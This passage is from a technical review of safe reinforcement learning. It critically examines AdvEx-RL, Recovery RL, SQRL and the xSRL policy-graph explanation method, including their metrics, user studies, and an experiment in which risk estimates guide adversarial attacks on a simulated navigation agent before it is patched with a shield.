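100 × (steps before the violation) / (maximum episode length)

Success-Safety(%) also accounts for progress towards the goal:

Success-Safety(%) = (D_max − D) / (D_max − D_min) × Safety(%)

where D is the agent's distance from the goal, D_max the largest possible distance and D_min the distance that counts as success. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps, D_max is 50 and D_min is 1. An agent that crashes after 60 steps, 10 units from the goal, scores 60% for safety and 49% for success-safety. An agent that stays at the start scores 100% and 0%.

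The attacks replaced some of the agent's actions with either random actions or harmful ones chosen by an adversary, called alternative adversarial actions (AAA). Without attacks, the baselines had optimal safety scores. Most deteriorated as the attack rate rose, and more under AAA than under random actions. Recovery RL performed second best under attack, and plain SAC did reasonably well even though it has no safety mechanism.

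AdvEx-RL did best, and its lowest averages over 100 episodes were above 75 for Safety(%) and above 80 for Success-Safety(%). It is odd that the second minimum is higher, because Success-Safety(%) multiplies Safety(%) by a factor that can hardly exceed 1. A minimum of 80 for the combined score would normally mean a minimum of about 80 for safety too.

In Navigation 1, Rahman and colleagues also varied the dynamics, such as air resistance and noise, ten times as much as in training. Every method performed worse, but AdvEx-RL still performed best.

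An agent that scores 75% may be less safe than it sounds, because the score doesn't measure how often the agent crashes. An agent that crashed in every episode, always three-quarters of the way through the allowed time, would score 75%, and so would one that crashed immediately in a quarter of its episodes and never in the rest. An engineer would need to know the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

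The comparison also favours methods with a shield. Five of the seven baselines have no runtime check, so nothing can correct a harmful action once an attacker has inserted it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Recovery RL came second because it learned from demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Another likely reason is that it was the only baseline with a second policy ready to take over. A shield gives no such advantage if the attacker acts after it.

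### Showing people which policy is in control

With separate task and safety policies, an engineer can record which one chose each action. A single policy trained for both goals doesn't show whether the agent turned left to save time or to avoid a wall.

Rahman and colleagues showed 41 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a graph of the agent's behaviour in Navigation 2. The graph was an early version of those used in xSRL. More than 80% correctly identified the agent's next action in ordinary conditions and under attack, and more than 90% did so when the safety policy was also active. About 70% could tell whether the attacked agent would end up in danger when the safety policy was off, and about 85% could tell when it was on. These were true-or-false questions, so guessing would give 50%.

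The participants did worse on questions about why the agent had failed or escaped. About 73% understood how the safety policy protected the agent overall. Everyone saw the graphs, so the study can't show how much the graphs helped.

### Recovery RL: learning from staged crashes

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, also use two policies and a risk critic, but they want to prevent accidents while the agent is still learning its task. Their critic follows the rule

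Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 in a state that violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at a violation, because the episode ends there. A recovery policy, trained to minimise Q_risk, takes over when the task policy proposes an action above the threshold. The critic estimates the risk for the whole system, including future rescues, so it is less pessimistic than the adversary's critic.

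The critic and the recovery policy first learn from demonstrations of failure. In the navigation tasks, a simple program starts the agent at random places and steers it into the nearest obstacle. For Navigation 2, this produced 8,000 recorded steps, of which 778 contained violations. Rahman and colleagues criticise Recovery RL for relying heavily on such data, and in a robot-arm task Recovery RL did much worse without the demonstrations. But AdvEx-RL also learns from deliberate crashes, so the two methods differ less than it first appears. AdvEx-RL's adversary has the advantage of finding crashes that the designers didn't think of.

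Thananjeyan and colleagues also have a remedy for deadlock. When the recovery policy replaces an action, they record the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. If the robot proposes "ahead" and the recovery policy moves it back, the task policy learns that "ahead" leads backwards and wastes a step. This gives it an incentive to try the detour. Without this relabelling, the agent in the robot-arm task rarely succeeded. AdvEx-RL can't correct a deadlock this way because its shield works only after training, when the task policy no longer learns.

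In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method. Its remaining violations show two ways a shield can fail. In Maze, about 83% of the violations occurred while the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the rescue failed or came too late. When a real surgical robot had to avoid obstacles using camera images, every violation occurred while the task policy was in control, because the critic had missed the danger.

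### SQRL: one policy for the task and for safety

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan and colleagues present SQRL, which filters out risky actions instead of using a rescue policy. The agent first learns a policy and a safety critic together on an easier task, in a setting where accidents are acceptable, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task, using the critic to estimate the risk of its actions. At each step, it samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and picks from the rest. If none is safe enough, it takes the least risky one.

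The training objective also includes safety. Leaving out SAC's entropy bonus, it is

maximise E[r(s, a) + ν · (ε − Q_safe(s, a))]

where ε is the risk threshold and ν is a weight that training adjusts. To avoid excessive pessimism, the critic learns from episodes in which the agent has already discarded risky actions.

In one test, which closely resembles the robot's room, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way around. It went around with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with 0.2. With SQRL, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, roughly a third as often as with plain SAC. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped it least often, but plain SAC rotated it better.

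The threshold can be hard to choose. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared several safety critics with the true answer in a simple system. SQRL's critic correctly identified most safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

| | AdvEx-RL | Recovery RL | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the critic assumes after the action | The adversary's | The agent's, with rescues | The agent's, without risky actions |
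| Source of accidents for training | A trained adversary | Staged crashes, then the agent's own | Practice on an easier task |
| Response to a risky action | The safety policy takes over | The recovery policy takes over | The agent picks another action |
| Training of the task policy | Separate from safety | With the recovery policy active | Together with safety |

### Adversaries that keep learning

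AdvEx-RL trains its adversary once, with no safety policy to resist it, so the adversary learns to crash an unprotected agent but not to defeat the shield. Other methods train both sides together. *SAAC* (Flet-Berliac and Basu, 2022) treats safe reinforcement learning as a game in which an adversary tries to break the safety constraint while the agent learns its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) trains a task policy and a safety policy, each with its own adversary. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) combines adversarial training with game theory to produce safety controllers for robots whose real dynamics differ from the simulation by a limited amount. In these designs, the safety policy learns to limit the harm an opponent can do, which is a more direct goal than AdvEx-RL's goal of acting unlike the adversary.

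*RECREG* (2026) instead changes how the shield measures risk. It trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible, and the shield lets the task policy act as long as the backup policy could still keep the agent safe with high enough probability. This measure is similar to Pranger and Könighofer's, so the shield would intervene later than AdvEx-RL's.

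## xSRL: a graph of behaviour with estimated reward and risk

AdvEx-RL makes an agent safer but doesn't explain its behaviour. xSRL reuses some of AdvEx-RL's components and adds an explanation in the form of a graph of the agent's behaviour. Each node shows the reward and safety cost the agent can expect from there. Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL in two of the tasks used for AdvEx-RL, Maze and Navigation 2. Their main results come from an agent trained with SAC in Navigation 2.

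### Why reward and risk need separate numbers

A single value can't show whether the agent faces a small certain loss or a small chance of a large one, as in the Ms. Pac-Man ghost example.

Reward decomposition could tell them apart if the agent's reward included a penalty for collisions. Shefin and colleagues object that many safe agents learn from rewards without such a penalty. In AdvEx-RL, for instance, a separate policy handles safety, so the task policy's reward has no safety component to split off. Shefin and colleagues therefore estimate risk from the recorded costs, whatever reward the agent learned from.

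They also want both local and global explanations. An engineer can tell from two numbers for one moment that the robot is in danger, but not how it got there or whether it usually gets out. A graph of the whole policy shows the route, but the original version of CAPS, the team's earlier graph method, didn't mark which parts were dangerous.

Separating risk from reward helps only with harms to which the designers assigned a cost. If they assigned no cost to knocking over a vase, the estimated risk of driving into one is zero, and the graph will show that route as safe.

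### The task critic and the risk critic

The risk critic assumes that the agent follows its own policy after action a:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σ γ_riskᵏ · c(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ)]

The sum starts at k = 0, the present step, and runs to the end of the episode, with γ_risk as the discount factor. The task critic has the same form, with reward r in place of cost c and its own discount factor:

Q_task(s, a) = E[Σ γ_taskᵏ · r(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ)]

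In these tasks an episode ends at the first violation, so if a violation counts as 1 and there is no discount, Q_risk is the probability of a collision.

A network learns Q_risk from recorded steps. The usual method is to move its estimate for each step towards the Bellman target, which is the cost of the step plus the discounted estimate for the next one:

target = c(sₜ, aₜ) + γ_risk · E[Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

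The loss printed in the xSRL paper leaves out the immediate cost and the discount factor. It only compares the estimate for one step with the estimate for the next, so a critic that returned 0 everywhere would have zero loss no matter how often the agent crashed. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Shefin and colleagues describe the target as the discounted sum of costs and list the cost of each step among the training data.

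In the room with two tables, the robot may slip on its fifth step, with a probability of 0.02. With γ_risk = 0.9, the target just before that step is 0.02. One step earlier, the immediate cost is 0 and the target is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. At the starting door, the target is 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or about 0.013. A threshold of 0.015 would flag the robot near the slippery spot but not at the door, even though its chance of crashing is the same at both, so the discount factor partly determines which states count as safety-critical.

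An engineer can train both critics for any fixed policy without access to the agent's weights. Many agents already have a task critic from their own training, which xSRL can reuse. For a SAC agent, that critic's values include the bonus for varied behaviour as well as reward.

### How CAPS turns states into a graph

An agent that moves on a continuous surface may never visit exactly the same state twice, and a graph with one node per state would be unreadable. CAPS, short for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, groups similar states together. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, describe a process that amounts to five steps:

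1. A user writes simple true-or-false descriptions of the environment, such as "at the bottom" or "moving right slowly", and puts those that can't be true together in the same group.
2. The program records up to 500 time steps of the agent's behaviour, including its actions and its estimates of future reward.
3. A clustering algorithm called CLTree sorts the recorded states into groups, which become the nodes.
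4. The program draws arrows between the nodes for the agent's actions, with the probability of each transition.
5. It labels each node with the descriptions that apply to most of its states.

CLTree finds the groups by adding artificial points, spread evenly over all possible values, and training a decision tree to tell them from the real states. The resulting tree draws boundaries around the regions where real states are dense. Cutting the tree off at a lower height merges neighbouring regions and produces a smaller graph.

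CAPS picks the height that minimises

value error + average action entropy + α · (number of nodes)

The value error measures how well the graph's transitions account for the agent's estimates of future reward. For each node, it compares the average estimate with the discounted average over the next nodes. The printed formula omits the reward the agent receives on the way, so even a perfect graph can have some error. The action entropy is 0 if the agent takes the same action in all of a node's states, and grows as the actions become more mixed. Small nodes reduce both terms. The last term, weighted by α, keeps the graph small enough to read.

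The transition probabilities come from counting recorded steps. If a node holds 20 steps and 15 lead to a second node, the arrow between them gets a probability of 0.75. A description goes into a node's label if the share of states it fits is above a threshold. CAPS joins two descriptions with "and" if they are strongly correlated and come from different groups. Otherwise, it joins them with "or".

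The graph for Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car out of a valley, shows how this can help. On the graph, the car tries different actions at the bottom until it gets high up the left slope, then stops accelerating and lets its momentum carry it over the right-hand hill. Most people would expect it to accelerate towards the goal on the right.

CAPS also outlines some nodes in red as critical. For policies that choose actions by probability, these are the 10% of nodes where the agent is, on average, most certain of its action. The extended version of the paper, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), at one point calls such states "safety-critical", but the measure does not account for safety. A robot that always drives straight would be certain of its choice whether it was heading into a table or across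 an empty floor.

### Reading the plain graph

McCalmon and colleagues tested whether people without special training could use a CAPS graph. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a frame from Mountain Car, picked the node that matched it, and predicted the agent's next action. With the CAPS graph, 78% of 46 responses had the right node, 87% the right action and 70% both. With the better of two earlier kinds of policy graph, 16% had both right. Without a graph, 3% of responses had the right action, below the 33% expected from guessing among three actions. This confirms that the car's behaviour is counterintuitive.

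The differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). The paper's headline figures, 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, are less representative because they come from the 20 slowest responses to each. The comparison also favours CAPS because the other graphs had no verbal labels. It is therefore good evidence that a labelled graph helps people, but weaker evidence that CAPS groups states better than the other methods.

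### What xSRL adds to the nodes and arrows

xSRL starts from a CAPS graph and attaches the critics' estimates to each node. For a node B that contains n recorded states, the risk is

Q_risk(B) = (1/n) · Σ E[Q_risk(sᵢ, a)]

where E averages over the actions the policy might take in state sᵢ. The calculation for Q_task is the same. Shefin and colleagues write the result as Q_risk(B, a), as if each action had its own value, but the formula averages over actions and so gives each node a single number. Suppose the robot goes ahead half the time, with a risk of 0.6, and turns left the other half, with no risk. The node shows 0.3, which doesn't tell the engineer that going ahead is the dangerous choice.

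The second addition is a label on each arrow, for agents that have separate task and safety policies. The label is "task decision" if the task policy made most of the choices in that node and "safety decision" if the safety policy did. An engineer can then see where the shield usually intervenes. But the label can hide frequent interventions, because an arrow is still labelled "task decision" if the safety policy takes over in 45% of the node's states. The unpatched SAC agent and SQRL don't have two policies, so their graphs don't have these labels.

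Before xSRL, Liu and colleagues had added a failure probability to each node of the CAPS graph. They trained a small network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given state, and averaged its predictions over the states in each node. That network predicted failure at the task, which in some environments includes taking too long, whereas xSRL's risk critic measures violations of a safety constraint.

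They also tested the failure probabilities on about 50 students, who could ask the program what would happen if the agent did something else. Nearly all of them could read a risk estimate from the graph. In Mountain Car, 97.7% correctly gave the agent's chance of failure at the start, and in a simpler grid task 94.1% did. Confidence in understanding the agent rose for 47.7% of students and fell for 18.2% in Mountain Car, and rose for 29.4% and fell for 19.6% in the grid task. The paper's abstract reports an increase for 68.2% of users, which matches neither task.

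### An average can hide a dangerous state

If a node contains three states with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, its average risk is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the node looks safe, although one of its states is very dangerous.

Such mixtures are likely because CAPS groups states by their features, the agent's action and its estimate of future reward, but not by risk. In the gap between the tables, a robot in the middle and one a few centimetres to the side have nearly the same position, take the same action and have similar estimated rewards, but their risks may differ greatly. The verbal label can also hide the riskier state, since a description that fits only one state in three may fall below the threshold for inclusion.

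Averaging can also make the graph flag a fairly safe state. Risks of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.57, so the graph flags all three states, including the first. This error matters more to an attacker with a limited number of attacks than to an engineer, who loses some time checking a harmless state.

The shield in xSRL isn't affected by either error because it checks Q_risk for the individual state and action. But the errors can mislead engineers who base decisions on the graph. A simple remedy would be to print each node's highest risk, or its share of states above the threshold, beside the average. In the first example, the average is 0.4, the maximum is 0.9 and one state in three is above the threshold. Adding risk to the features used for clustering would separate the dangerous states earlier, but it would also make the graph larger.

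Neither remedy helps with states missing from the recordings. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a particular state, a sample of 500 steps has about a 61% chance of missing it.

### How closely the graph matches the agent

Shefin and colleagues tested fidelity on five versions of an agent: SAC in ordinary conditions, SAC with an attack rate of 50%, SAC with the AdvEx-RL patch, SAC with the Recovery RL patch, and an agent trained with SQRL. For each, they ran about 2,000 time steps and averaged the results over five graphs.

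| Agent | Action match | Risk error | Reward error | Policy match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% | – |
| SAC, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% | – |
| AdvEx-RL patch | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% | 59.2% |
| Recovery RL patch | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% | – |

The action match, the share of actions the graph predicted correctly, was highest for the unattacked SAC agent and fell to about a third for the patched agents and SQRL. Movements in Navigation 2 are continuous, so the program has to sort them into categories to count matches, and how good a score of a third is depends on the number of categories. With four equally common directions, for example, guessing would give 25%.

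Some mismatches are unavoidable if the policy samples its actions at random. Even so, an engineer who used the graph to predict a patched agent's next action would usually be wrong, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to check a patch.

The policy match is how often the graph correctly identified the policy in control. It was 94.7% for Recovery RL, but Shefin and colleagues explain that the task policy took most of the actions. If it took 95% of them, labelling every arrow "task decision" would be right 95% of the time. The label matters most for the AdvEx-RL patch, where the graph was right 59.2% of the time. Always naming the more active policy would be right at least half the time, so the labels may add little there.

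The error for the critic values is a normalised root mean squared error, which is the typical gap between the graph's value and the value for the agent itself, divided by a scale such as the range of values. If risks run from 0 to 1 and the range is the scale, an error of 33.2% means a typical gap of about 0.33. A node that shows a risk of 0.4 could then easily represent a state whose risk is above a threshold of 0.5.

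Shefin and colleagues say in the introduction that xSRL produces accurate graphs with less than 33.5% error in risk estimation, even under attack. Only the AdvEx-RL patch meets that figure in the table. The error averages 46.4% over the five agents and is 43.1% for SAC under attack.

The xSRL paper attributes AdvEx-RL's good result to its safety policy, and SQRL's high risk error to learning the task and safety together, so it recommends separate safety policies. The data only partly support this. Recovery RL also has a separate safety policy, yet its risk error of 48.4% is higher than that of SAC, which has no safety mechanism. The paper suggests that Recovery RL's staged demonstrations may not cover every risky situation. This is plausible, but with only one agent of each kind, the result could have many other causes.

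A low error would still not prove that the risk estimates are right. To check whether states with an estimated risk of 0.5 lead to a collision half the time, one would have to run the agent from those states and count the collisions.

### Nine groups of thirty people

To test whether people understand the graphs, Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 participants from among second-year students at their university and through Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants. Each person saw one of the three agents with a safety mechanism and one of three explanations: the two critic values at the riskiest moments, the plain CAPS graph, or the xSRL graph. This made nine groups of 30.

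After an introduction to the task, everyone watched three videos. In the first, the agent reached its goal without an attack. In the second, it failed under attack, and in the third it succeeded under attack with a safety patch. Participants then answered three questions about the unprotected agent and the same three about the protected one:

- What will the agent probably do in a high-risk state?
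- Why did it choose that action?
- Will it reach the goal safely?

They earned $1.50, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Critic values only | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| Plain graph | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.37% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues predicted that xSRL would do better than either of the other explanations for both kinds of agent, and they write that the results confirm this. The results contradict the prediction for the unprotected agents, because xSRL and the plain graph tied. Adding risk estimates to the graph made no difference for these agents, where an engineer would need the estimates most.

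For the protected agents, xSRL led the plain graph by 3.7 percentage points, with 209 of 270 answers against 199 of 270. The paper's tables include no significance tests. A simple test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.32, so if the two explanations were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person gave three of the answers.

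Either graph's advantage over the critic values alone is more convincing for the unprotected agents, at 12 percentage points. The same simple test gives a p-value of about 0.004, though it again treats answers from the same person as independent. Numbers for a few risky moments seem harder to interpret than a picture of the whole route.

### A figure that doesn't fit

The results for individual agents contain an inconsistency.

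| Explanation | AdvEx-RL patch | Recovery RL patch | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic values only | 74.44% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Plain graph | 80% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| xSRL | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

The three groups are the same size, so the average of each row should equal the figure for protected agents in the previous table. It does for the critic values and xSRL, but the average for the plain graph is 64.5%, while the figure in the previous table is 73.7%.

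The 40.2% is probably the mistake. Each group gave 90 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 40.2%, though one does for each of the other eight figures. The reported average of 73.7% would require 61 correct answers in the Recovery RL group, or 67.8%.

Taken at face value, the 40.2% would mean that xSRL nearly doubled people's understanding of the Recovery RL agent. With 67.8%, the improvement is 11 points for that agent, 1 point for the AdvEx-RL patch and −1 for SQRL.

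Shefin and colleagues also predicted that people would find agents with separate safety policies easier to understand than SQRL. The scores with xSRL fit this prediction, but people gave only eight more correct answers out of 90 for the AdvEx-RL patch than for SQRL, which could easily be chance. With the plain graph, people did better on SQRL than on the Recovery RL patch, whether the correct figure is 40.2% or 67.8%.

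The study also had no group that saw the videos without an explanation. A participant who had just watched the unprotected agent fail and the patched one succeed could answer the third question from memory. McCalmon and colleagues included a group without a graph, so their study can show how much the graph helped.

An earlier study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), avoids this problem by having participants rank pairs of reward components, such as high speed, by how much an agent prioritised them. Watching an agent succeed or fail once doesn't reveal that ranking. The study also varied the selection of moments separately from the explanation attached to them. In a similar test of xSRL, participants could judge which of two unfamiliar states had the higher collision risk.

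### Choosing the safer agent

In the final question, participants compared the vulnerable and patched agents under the same attack and picked the safer one. This task is closer to a decision an engineer might have to make, and it is the most direct test of whether showing the risk helps. xSRL had no consistent advantage on it.

| Explanation | AdvEx-RL patch | Recovery RL patch | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
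| Critic values only | 40% | 93.33% | 76.67% |
| Plain graph | 83.33% | 90% | 80% |
| xSRL | 70% | 90% | 83.33% |

Each group had 30 people. Compared with the plain graph, xSRL led four fewer people to choose correctly for the AdvEx-RL patch, the same number for Recovery RL and one more for SQRL. In total, 76 of 90 people chose correctly with the plain graph and 73 of 90 with xSRL. These differences are too small to show that either is better.

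Shefin and colleagues suggest that both graphs helped because they show the agent's path from the start to its final success or failure. If so, participants may have chosen by looking at the endings, with the risk estimates along the way contributing little. An engineer checking an agent before its first accident wouldn't have a failed ending to examine.

The group shown only critic values for the AdvEx-RL patch scored 40% in the table on choosing the safer agent, which is worse than a coin toss, although a result that low could be luck. The same group answered 74.44% of the comprehension questions about the protected agent correctly, the best score for that explanation. Doing well on questions about an agent's behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee sound judgement about its safety.

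People were also not very sure of their choices. The share who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 ranged from 42.86% to 72.4%. For the Recovery RL agent, 90% chose correctly with the plain graph, but only 44.83% felt confident. With the critic values, those figures were 93.33% and 72.4%.

The participants were mostly new to the subject, but Shefin and colleagues intend xSRL partly for developers who debug agents. A developer who knows what a Q-value means may get more from the two numbers than a student who has just learned the term. A study could test this by giving developers an agent with a known fault and measuring how quickly they find it with each kind of graph.

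### Later work on the graph

There appears to be no independent replication of these user studies. Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has instead extended the method.

One extension, *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025), feeds a CAPS graph into Storm, a model checker. A model checker uses a set of states and transition probabilities to calculate whether a requirement holds, for example that the chance of ever reaching a collision is below 1%. If Storm finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe, because the graph may omit critical transitions and the recordings may not cover every situation. The method then uses its risk estimates to guide a search for failures.

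The paper treats a violation found in the graph as proof that the policy is unsafe, but merging states may create routes the agent never takes. Suppose a node combines two positions in the gap, one in the middle and one at the edge. A robot that comes from the door always arrives in the middle and gets through, while one that comes from the side arrives at the edge and hits a table. The graph shows a route from the door through the shared node to the table, although no robot ever follows it. An engineer would need to reproduce the violation in the simulator to confirm that the fault is real.

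*AEGIS-RL* combines a graph of local and global explanations with model checking and a risk-guided search for failures. It also adds a shield that switches to a fallback policy when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The graph becomes part of an automated check, so its usefulness no longer depends only on what a person notices in it.

Three of xSRL's four designers have since worked on teams of agents. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe xSRL as limited to single agents. In a team, the first agent to behave strangely may only be reacting to a teammate's failure, which a graph of one agent's policy can't show.

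The new method looks for the agent where the failure began. It changes each agent's observation very slightly and measures how far the policy's response departs from a straight-line prediction. A departure well above the agent's normal range means small changes in its observation could now change its behaviour sharply. The method flags the first agent to cross its threshold, then uses the team's critics to check whether a teammate's actions were amplifying the disturbance. It then produces a graph whose arrows show how the failure spread from agent to agent.

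In StarCraft II and a simpler coordination task, the method identified the original source of failure in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. This is a stricter test than asking people what they understood, because the experimenters knew which agent they had attacked. The method assumes that each episode has only one original failure, and it requires the agents' gradients, whereas xSRL's critics work without access to the policy's internals.

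## xSRL: attacking a navigation agent and patching it

The xSRL graph shows where an agent's estimated risk is highest, so an attacker can use it to decide where to attack. Shefin and colleagues used it to attack their SAC agent in the Navigation 2 obstacle course, then patched the agent and attacked it again.

### From the first graph to the patched agent

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the agent for 500 episodes and build an xSRL graph from the recordings.
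2. Use the graph to find the states with the highest risk.
3. Run the agent for another 500 episodes. When it reaches one of those states, replace its action, at a set rate, with one chosen by AdvEx-RL's adversary.
4. Build a second graph from the attacked episodes and compare it with the first.
5. Add a shield and a safety policy that supplies the substitute actions.
6. Repeat the attack on the patched agent and build a third graph.

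This attacker needs to control the agent's commands and know its position at each moment. Developers testing their own agent in a simulator can easily get the position. An outsider would find that harder, but wouldn't need the agent's weights, because neither the adversary nor the risk critic requires them.

### Two thresholds and one worked step

A state s is safety-critical if the task policy chooses at least one action a there for which

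Q_risk(s, a) > ε

where ε is the threshold for the attack. The shield has a threshold of its own, T, and replaces an action if

Q_risk(s, a) > T

Shefin and colleagues set T separately for each environment by testing how sensitive the results are to it.

The first rule is very broad for a SAC agent, which draws its actions from a bell curve and so has some chance of taking almost any action. Taken literally, the rule counts a state as safety-critical if even one very unlikely action there is dangerous. In the experiment, Shefin and colleagues instead attacked the nodes with high average risk and forced actions in a fixed share of the states inside them, so the attack has the same problem with averages as the graph.

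To see the rules at work, suppose ε is 0.3, T is 0.4, and the agent is passing an obstacle on its right. The task policy proposes "ahead", with a risk of 0.35. This is above 0.3, so the state is safety-critical. At an attack rate of 50%, the adversary replaces "ahead" with "right" half the time, and "right" has a risk of 0.95. Without a shield, the average risk is

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.65

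With the shield, "ahead" still goes through, because 0.35 is below 0.4. The shield blocks "right", and the safety policy steers left instead, with a risk of 0.05. The average is now

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20

The patched agent is safer under attack than when left alone, because only the attack triggers the safety policy. An engineer might lower T for that reason, but at T = 0.3 the shield would also block the agent's own choice here. In general, if T is no higher than ε, the shield overrules the agent's risky choices at every state the attack targets, even when no one is attacking. The original policy would be unchanged but would no longer make those decisions. The body of the xSRL paper gives no values for the two thresholds, so it's unclear how much of the patched agent's behaviour near obstacles still comes from the original policy.

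### What happened in Navigation 2

According to the paper's introduction, the attack reduced the SAC agent's safety by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. The experiment section lists attack rates of 0, 25, 75 and 100%, so it isn't clear which test produced this figure.

The figure also doesn't say how often the agent crashed, because Safety(%), the measure borrowed from AdvEx-RL, counts the time before a violation.

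Shefin and colleagues then ran the same attack on three protected agents and plotted the results without stating exact values. The attack affected the unprotected SAC agent most. It affected the agent with the AdvEx-RL patch least, changing both its safety and its progress towards the goal only a little, so that agent wasn't just staying safe by standing still. The Recovery RL patch and SQRL were in between. Shefin and colleagues also ran tests in Maze, but the body of the paper discusses only Navigation 2.

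Two features of the comparison make the ranking harder to interpret. First, SQRL trains the whole agent for the task and safety together, so it isn't a patch in the same sense. Second, the attack rate is a share of the risky states, not a fixed number of forced actions, so an agent that turns away early enters fewer risky states and faces fewer attacks. Facing fewer attacks is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the agent copes better with each one.

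### The missing attack at random moments

Shefin and colleagues don't report an attack at random moments, so their experiment can't measure how much the explanation contributed to the damage.

In the nearest comparison, AdvEx-RL, Rahman and colleagues attacked a SAC agent in Maze and Navigation 2 with the same kind of adversarial action, but without using an explanation to choose when to attack. They describe the agent's safety under attack as reasonable. Since the guided attack reduced the agent's safety by 72%, choosing when to attack may have helped a lot. The guided attack may even have done more damage with fewer forced actions, because it acted only in the risky nodes.

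This is only suggestive, because the two papers may have used separately trained agents and "reasonable" is imprecise. That description also can't apply to every attack rate, since at 100% the unguided adversary makes all the decisions and should crash almost any agent.

A proper test would compare three attacks with the same number of forced actions. The first would act at random moments, the second at the individual states with the highest Q_risk, and the third in the risky nodes of the graph. The difference in effect between the first two attacks would measure the value of the risk critic, and the difference between the last two would measure what the graph adds.

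The critic would probably beat random timing easily. If two of the ten steps in the robot's route are in the gap, a single forced sideways step at a random moment hits a table 20% of the time, while a well-timed one always does. The graph would probably do slightly worse than the critic alone because it averages over states, but it has the advantage that a person can read it.

### Where the shield has to sit

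A shield can stop a forced action only if it checks the command after the attacker has changed it:

task policy → attacker → shield → motors

In the worked step, the shield receives "right", estimates its risk at 0.95 and blocks it. If the shield came before the attacker, it would approve "ahead", which has a risk of 0.35. The attacker would then replace "ahead" with "right", and the agent would hit the obstacle. In that order, the attacker could also overwrite any action the safety policy chose.

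The xSRL paper describes the shield as checking actions from the task policy, but doesn't specify whether it acts before or after the attacker. The attacks barely affected the agent patched with AdvEx-RL, even at high attack rates, so the shield probably acted after the attacker. A shield acting before the attacker could help only by keeping the agent out of the risky states altogether.

This order fits an attacker who has broken into the route-planning software but can't reach the motor controller, where the shield runs. It doesn't cover an attacker who can access the controller or alter the risk critic, the safety policy or the sensor readings that the critic and policy use. An engineer would have to protect all of these before relying on a shield.

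### A risk estimate for an agent that no longer exists

The shield in xSRL uses the same risk critic as the graph. Q_risk(s, a) is the risk of taking action a in state s if the original task policy makes every later decision without interference. Neither condition holds for a patched agent under attack. Q_risk overestimates the risk by ignoring the shield's later corrections and underestimates it by ignoring the attacker's later interference.

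Say the agent is about to enter a gap, and its own chance of a collision after "ahead" is 0.02. An attacker will force a sideways step in the gap half the time, and that step always causes a collision. The chance of a collision is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51

which is about 25 times the critic's estimate. If a shield catches every sideways step and the safety policy always gets the agent out, the chance falls to 0.01. The same action in the same place can therefore carry a risk of 0.02, 0.51 or 0.01, depending on who controls the steps that follow. The critic returns 0.02 in all three cases.

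The critic may also misjudge the risk in places the original agent rarely visited, because it has little data from them. The attacker and the safety policy can both take the agent to such places. If the critic underestimates the risk there, the shield won't intervene.

AdvEx-RL's original shield uses the adversary's more pessimistic critic. Shefin and colleagues replaced this critic with their own, so their AdvEx-RL patch differs slightly from the system Rahman and colleagues tested, and the earlier results may not apply to it.

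Developers could train a new critic on recordings of the patched agent. The new critic would make the shield intervene at different times, which would change the agent's behaviour again, so they might have to retrain the critic several times. Recovery RL avoids the problem by training its critic with the recovery policy already active.

The same issue affects the comparison of graphs. If the critic stays fixed, a given state and action have the same risk before the attack, during it and after the patch. A node's risk can then fall only if the agent visits different states or takes different actions there, so the graph can't show that having the safety policy available has made a position safer. The body of the paper doesn't say whether Shefin and colleagues retrained the critic for each graph.

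### What "without retraining" involves

xSRL leaves the task policy alone but still needs a trained risk critic, adversary and safety policy. The adversary and the safety policy can be reused for other agents in the same environment, because neither depends on a particular task policy. The risk critic describes one agent and needs new training for each.

The graph plays no part in the patch, so developers who never looked at it would have ended up with the same patched agent.

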